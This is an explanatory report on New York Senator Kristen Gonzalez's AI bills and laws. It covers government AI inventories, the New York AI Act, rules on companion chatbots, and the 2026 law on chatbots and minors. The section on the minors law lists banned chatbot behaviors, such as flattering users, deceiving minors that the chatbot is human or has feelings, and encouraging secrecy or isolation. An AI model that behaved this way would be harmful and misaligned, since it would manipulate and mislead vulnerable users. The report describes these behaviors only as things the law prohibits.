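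The first section of S8831 repeals the article outright, but the official online code still printed it in its February 27, 2026 revision. New York State Technology Law's *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026) marks the article "Repealed July 1, 2028," so a reader could wrongly conclude that impact assessments remain compulsory until then. The date probably comes from a later section of S8831, which makes the rest of the 2025 law expire in 2028.

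### What agencies have disclosed

The best evidence that the state needed more oversight came from an audit that its elected comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published on April 3, 2025, seven weeks after Hochul signed the first rewrite. The audit covered the state's AI policy and AI use at four agencies: the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. DiNapoli found that central guidance was inadequate and created a risk of irresponsible use, according to *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a* (2025), which reproduced the findings on the legal blog Public Personnel Law. Route Fifty's *States explore uneven approaches to AI regulations* (2025) reported that the state had no inventory of its AI tools. Some of the uses were sensitive, such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit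 finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025).

The audit described conditions as of late 2024, before any part of Gonzalez's law on agencies' AI use took effect. It therefore supports her case for a law but cannot show whether the law works. DiNapoli also predicted that the coming inventory would miss some uses of AI. ITS revised its policy in March 2025 in response to his findings.

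ITS published the first inventory on December 30, 2025. Thirteen of roughly 100 state agencies listed a total of 19 programs. The programs included Google Translate, which the Department of State uses for forms, and companion robots for lonely older people.

The state's AI inventory rested on both its AI policy and the statute, though New York Focus attributed it to the policy. The January 2024 policy required agencies to record each AI system in an inventory, but the comptroller found no inventory more than a year later. The amended law required ITS to maintain one and post it on the state's open data website every December 30. The published dataset, *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025), follows that schedule and uses the statute's wording to define its scope, covering systems that "directly impact the public." Agencies began reporting in March 2025, a month after Hochul signed the amendment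 and before it took effect. The law probably helped get the inventory published, though the audit also put pressure on the state.

New York Focus found several well-known programs missing from the inventory. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. DiNapoli had mentioned that system in a newspaper op-ed seven months before the inventory came out, as Public Personnel Law's *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence [AI] systems* (2025) shows. The Office of Children and Family Services did not appear, although it had publicized a contractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers. The state's homeland security agency listed Dataminr, a service that scans for threats and has drawn criticism for surveilling protesters, but the State Police, who also use it, were absent from the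 inventory.

Some of these gaps may be lawful. Agencies can ask ITS to withhold a program for security or privacy reasons, and neither ITS nor the State Police would say whether the police had submitted anything. An agency missing from the list may have no AI that meets the definition. New York Focus also counted chatbots at seven county social services departments, but the statute refers only to state agencies. The figure of 13 in 100 does not measure how many agencies broke the rules, and examples taken from programs already in the news cannot show how many others are missing.

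ITS's director, Dru Rai, told a budget hearing in February 2026 that the list was probably "smaller than it should be," and according to a disclaimer, ITS had not independently validated the entries. An ITS spokesman defended the state's "extraordinary record" on transparency and said ITS had since given other agencies more documentation and training, but he did not say how many agencies had submitted programs. Clara Langevin, an AI policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, blamed ambiguous guidance, saying agencies could reasonably disagree about whether an internal tool that flags cases for investigation affects the public.

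Even when a program is on the list, its entry gives the public little information. One listed program is the Labor Department's use of Eightfold, a hiring platform, to match job seekers with employers. Plaintiffs are suing the company over its screening practices. The department said it had completed a risk assessment under the state's AI policy. Under the LOADinG Act as passed, it would probably have had to test Eightfold for bias and publish the results. When Gonzalez asked Rai at the February hearing how ITS was managing such risks, he said agencies "are responsible for taking the risk."

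In June 2026, ITS revised its policy again and dropped a requirement that certain agencies, including the Labor Department, carry out risk assessments jointly with ITS. It also narrowed the reporting rule from "state entities" to "state agencies," without saying whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority still had to report. The next inventory is due on December 30, 2026, as are the first lists of employment tools from local governments, schools and public universities.

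## What has she tried to require of private AI companies?

Gonzalez has sponsored three major bills on private AI companies, one of which is law. S9051-B, which Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, bans twelve chatbot features for users under 18. The New York AI Act (S1169), on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, passed the Senate in 2025 and 2026 but never the Assembly. S7263, on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, passed neither chamber. All three bills originally let people sue the companies. In May 2026, Gonzalez removed that right from the two chatbot bills and most of it from the New York AI Act.

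### The New York AI Act

The act regulates "high-risk" systems. Under the version the Senate passed in 2025, New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025), that label covers any system that serves as a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, along with any that would materially affect someone's rights, freedoms, safety or welfare. A consequential decision is one that significantly affects a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, any of these:

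- work, including pay, promotion and dismissal
- education and training
- housing
- adoption, reproductive services and child protection
- health care and health insurance
- financial services
- legal services

The 2025 version also listed law enforcement. The 2026 version drops it and exempts state and local governments and public universities.

"Substantial factor" is broader than it sounds, because it includes anything "capable of altering the outcome." If a bank's software scores a loan applicant and an employee makes the decision, the software is still high-risk as long as a different score could have changed the decision.

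The act puts duties on developers, which train a system or substantially change it, and on deployers, which use it or offer it to others. Both must take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, run a risk management program, file regular reports and commission audits. The first audit is due within six months of a system's release. After that, developers need one every year, while deployers need a second within a year and then one every two years. An auditor cannot have done other work for the company in the past twelve months, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

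The act would protect employees from retaliation if they report violations to the attorney general, and it would require companies to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. It would also ban social scoring, meaning AI that rates people's trustworthiness from their behavior or personality when the score leads to unjustified treatment.

Gonzalez changed much of the rest in May 2026. The table compares the 2025 text with the revision, S1169-B, which the New York State Senate also published as *New York artificial intelligence act* (2025).

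| Subject | S1169-A (2025) | S1169-B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a decision | Five business days | At the start of the company's dealings with the person |
| Right to opt out | Yes, a human decides instead | No, but a trained person must review every decision |
| Right to appeal to a human | Yes | Yes |
| Audits | By an independent auditor | By an independent auditor, or an employee if an outside audit would cost over 1% of the company's value |
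| Reports | To the attorney general, with a public database | To the Department of Financial Services, with no public database |
| Who can sue | Anyone harmed, and the attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $20,000 | $25,000 for developers, $10,000 for deployers |

The Senate passed the bill on June 12, 2025, but the Assembly did not act on it, and it went back to the Senate in January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*. Gonzalez's committee approved it again on May 21. She amended it on May 29, and it reached the Assembly on June 3 (BillTrack50's *NY S01169*), two days before the chamber's last votes on chatbots, but went no further. She would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

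### What companies objected to

Business groups objected most strongly to the lawsuits. If a company asked a court to dismiss a case under the 2025 version, the judge would have to presume that its system had broken the law and caused the harm. The company could rebut this only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. The Business Council's *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* called this "guilty until proven innocent." Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Consequential Decisions* pointed out that companies would have to meet the standard before either side had exchanged evidence, and predicted that they would feel pressure to settle.

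The Business Council's phrase goes too far, since the presumption decided whether a case could continue, not who won it. But a company that can't get a weak case dismissed early will often pay to end it, so the Partnership's prediction was reasonable. Gonzalez's revision kept the presumption for cases the attorney general brings. Both versions also treat a failure to take reasonable care against bias as discrimination under the state's Human Rights Law, which lets individuals sue, so some private lawsuits might have survived.

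The audits drew objections from both sides. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026), her office's account of the January 2026 hearing, records that Tech:NYC and the Business Software Alliance argued there were too few qualified auditors and no settled standards. Tech:NYC's Alex Spyropoulos thought companies would choose lenient auditors. Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project supported the bill, but she also said there was no existing framework for determining whether an algorithm passed or failed, and she wanted New York to write its own.

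Gonzalez chose a quicker solution in S1169-B, which would let companies meet its audit requirement with a satisfactory audit under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. Companies would have a standard they could look up, but they could meet the requirement without an auditor judging whether they had taken reasonable care against bias in a particular system.

Tech:NYC and TechNet also argued that existing discrimination law was enough. Tech:NYC suggested funding the attorney general to test AI systems undercover, as fair housing groups do with landlords. Gonzalez responded with a list of cases, including an Amazon résumé tool that screened out women and a Meta advertising system that steered Black users toward lower-quality colleges, and asked how undercover tests would have prevented them. Her examples show that discrimination happened despite existing law,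 but they don't refute the industry's claim that victims had a remedy under it.

Alex Peña of the Partnership for New York City made a better argument in his written testimony. He wrote that AI may discriminate less than people do, because a company can record and check what goes into a system and what comes out. That is a good reason not to ban AI from hiring, but only if someone does the checking, which the bill would have required. Gonzalez asked Peña whether the Partnership would accept regulation at any point, or whether its calls for more discussion would put it off forever. By Gonzalez's account, he did not answer the question about timing.

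One of her changes probably made the bill more expensive for businesses to comply with. Spyropoulos had complained that small businesses could not afford human review of every appeal, but S1169-B requires human review of every consequential decision, even if no one appeals.

### Companion chatbots in the 2025 budget

Gonzalez's first rules for chatbot companies became law through the state budget. They cover companion chatbots, which are programs designed to keep up a social or emotional relationship with the user. According to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*, the budget took provisions from two of her bills, S5668 and S934. Companies must detect signs that a user is considering suicide or self-harm and refer that user to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to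 a human, at least once a day and during conversations longer than three hours. The attorney general enforces the rules, and the penalties go to a suicide prevention fund.

The budget left out the central provision of S5668, which would make companies liable when a chatbot's false or harmful information causes a user financial or other harm. It also left out S934's broader requirement that all generative AI systems, not only companions, display a warning that their outputs may be inaccurate or inappropriate. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* shows that Gonzalez was still sponsoring both bills in early 2026.

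The rules took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. They cover users of all ages. Hochul's office says the governor proposed them, while Gonzalez's office presents them as the senator's legislation. Both may be right, since budget negotiations often combine proposals from several people.

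### Chatbots that pose as professionals

Gonzalez introduced S7263, a bill on AI chatbots, in April 2025. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026), she compared a chatbot that claims to be a doctor with a person who does the same, which is a crime in New York. She cited chatbots that had given users false medical license numbers. She wrote that her bill would not stop anyone from asking a chatbot for general information, as long as the chatbot was not "presenting that information as a licensed professional."

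The text at the time was broader than that. It banned "substantive" responses that would be a crime if a person gave them, and practicing medicine without a license is a crime even for someone who never claims to have one. Users could sue for damages even if they had been told that the chatbot was not human (Perkins Coie, *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*). An opinion piece, Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), accepted that impersonation was a real problem but argued that courts would have to guess where information ended and professional practice began. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, also opposed the bill (Clark, *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*, 2026). A committee of the New York State Bar Association supported it (*Memorandum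 in Support*, 2026).

On May 26, 2026, Gonzalez amended the bill to match her description. New York State Senate's *S. 7263--A* (2025) would ban companies from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, real or fictitious. A company would not be liable if a user deliberately evaded its safeguards. Only the attorney general could sue, for up to $15,000 a day, so the bill no longer gave users the "right to seek damages" Gonzalez had defended in March.

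The Senate still did not vote on the narrower bill. It sent the bill to the Rules Committee on June 5, where it had also ended the 2025 session. The Assembly's version reached the voting calendar on June 1 and went no further (LegiScan's *NY S07263*).

### The 2026 law on chatbots and minors

Gonzalez introduced S9051 on January 27, 2026, after developing it with the office of Attorney General Letitia James, which would enforce it, and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of technology. A survey by the group found that 72 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and 52 percent used one regularly (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The Senate passed the final version of the bill unanimously on June 4 (Pluribus News, *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*). The Assembly, where Alex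 Bores sponsored it, did the same the next day.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses." This includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, although press reports usually describe the law as covering companion chatbots. The law exempts customer service bots and tools for research, technical help or efficiency, but only if they can't respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally.

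For users under 18, the law bans features that:

1. suggest the chatbot is a person or character that is human, alive or has human emotions
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure
3. present its outputs as personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them
4. flatter the user
5. raise the user's emotions without a prompt, beyond a direct reply
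6. use health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session
7. deceive minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful use or abuse of drugs or alcohol
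10. encourage users to keep conversations secret, isolate themselves, or avoid help from professionals or suitable adults
11. put keeping the user engaged ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

The limit on memory could also affect useful products. For example, a general chatbot helping a fifteen-year-old with homework could not use what she told it last week about her dyslexia.

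### Age checks and penalties

A company may offer the banned features only to users it has checked are adults. It can avoid the checks by removing the features for everyone. Until the attorney general's age rules are in effect, companies must check age with a reasonable method that is hard to evade. They may accept a user's word alone that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult.

Companies must offer more than one method of checking age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. Most accounts of the law, including Yanes's, leave out the second option. It would allow an outside service to inspect an ID and tell the chatbot company only that the user is an adult. Companies may use age data only for this check and must delete it immediately afterward, unless another law requires them to keep it.

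The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, repayment of profits, and destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Her office must also run a website for complaints. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, nine weeks after Hochul signed it.

### Vague categories and free speech

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI, called several of the twelve categories broadly worded or undefined. She said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). For example, it is unclear under the law whether a chatbot that praises a student's good essay is engaging in flattery, or whether one stray sentence amounts to a "design feature." This matters because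 companies cannot fully predict what their chatbots will write, and each violation can cost $25,000.

The Business Council's memo on an earlier version, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from tools they increasingly need. Bores replied that legislators could no longer tell parents they were not taking their children's safety seriously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). When Hochul signed the bill, Gonzalez said it put "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children." These remarks explain why they wanted a law but don't help a company decide what counts as flattery. The attorney general can write rules to clarify the categories, but the law does not require her to.

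The Business Council also objected to the age checks, which it thought contradicted another part of the bill. The law defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18, yet it makes companies check the age of everyone who wants the restricted features. The two clauses can work together, but adults must also prove their age before they can use those features, for example to have a chatbot remember last week's conversation about a divorce. Deleting the data from these checks afterward reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to collect the data.

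*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (LaCasse and Levy, 2026) reports no free speech objections to the age checks, but a challenge is plausible. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages, because states may keep sexually explicit material from minors. That reasoning fits the ban on sexual content better than the bans on opinions and flattery. A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech.

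Gonzalez does not support every age check. On May 21, 2026, two weeks before the chatbot bill passed, she voted in committee against requiring age verification on pornography sites, and that bill failed (BillSponsor). The vote record doesn't include a reason, and she may have objected to that bill's method rather than to age checks in general.

### How California's law differs

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law to protect children who use chatbots in September 2026. It requires companies to assess the risks to children every year, publish the results and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). It also bans emotionally manipulative behavior and requires stronger parental controls, but Gluck told LaCasse that the main difference between the two states' laws was that California's relied on assessments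 while New York's listed prohibitions.

Compliance with New York's law is easier to check from outside the company. A parent or journalist can open a teenager's account, see whether the chatbot claims to have feelings, and file a complaint. California's approach depends more on the quality of its auditors, which was also the weak point of the New York AI Act. But an assessment can find dangers that nobody put on a list, and New York's law does not require companies to look for such dangers. The two laws could work well together, and a company operating in both states will have to follow both.

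### What changed before Hochul signed

The first version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" with minors. It would also have let injured users sue, and if a chatbot had encouraged someone to harm themselves, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury. Gonzalez removed both provisions in May, in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026). A family whose child dies after using a chatbot can still sue under ordinary liability law.

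The final version also no longer covers developers that supply a chatbot to another company without offering it to users themselves. It added the exemption for limited research and technical tools. Both earlier versions banned promoting serious physical harm to other people, as well as suicide and self-harm, but the final version no longer lists harm to others.

Some changes made the bill stricter. The first version banned flattery only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. Gonzalez replaced that with an outright ban, which is harder to apply. She also strengthened the age checks and moved up the start date, which was originally 180 days after signing and would have given companies until late April 2027.

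Supporters worried that Hochul would weaken the bill further, as she had done with the LOADinG Act. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, urged her to sign it "as passed." LaCasse, Levy and Yanes mention no chapter amendment in their accounts of the signing, and the terms they describe match the bill that passed. This doesn't rule out an amendment, which would normally follow in January, when companies will already have to comply with the current law.
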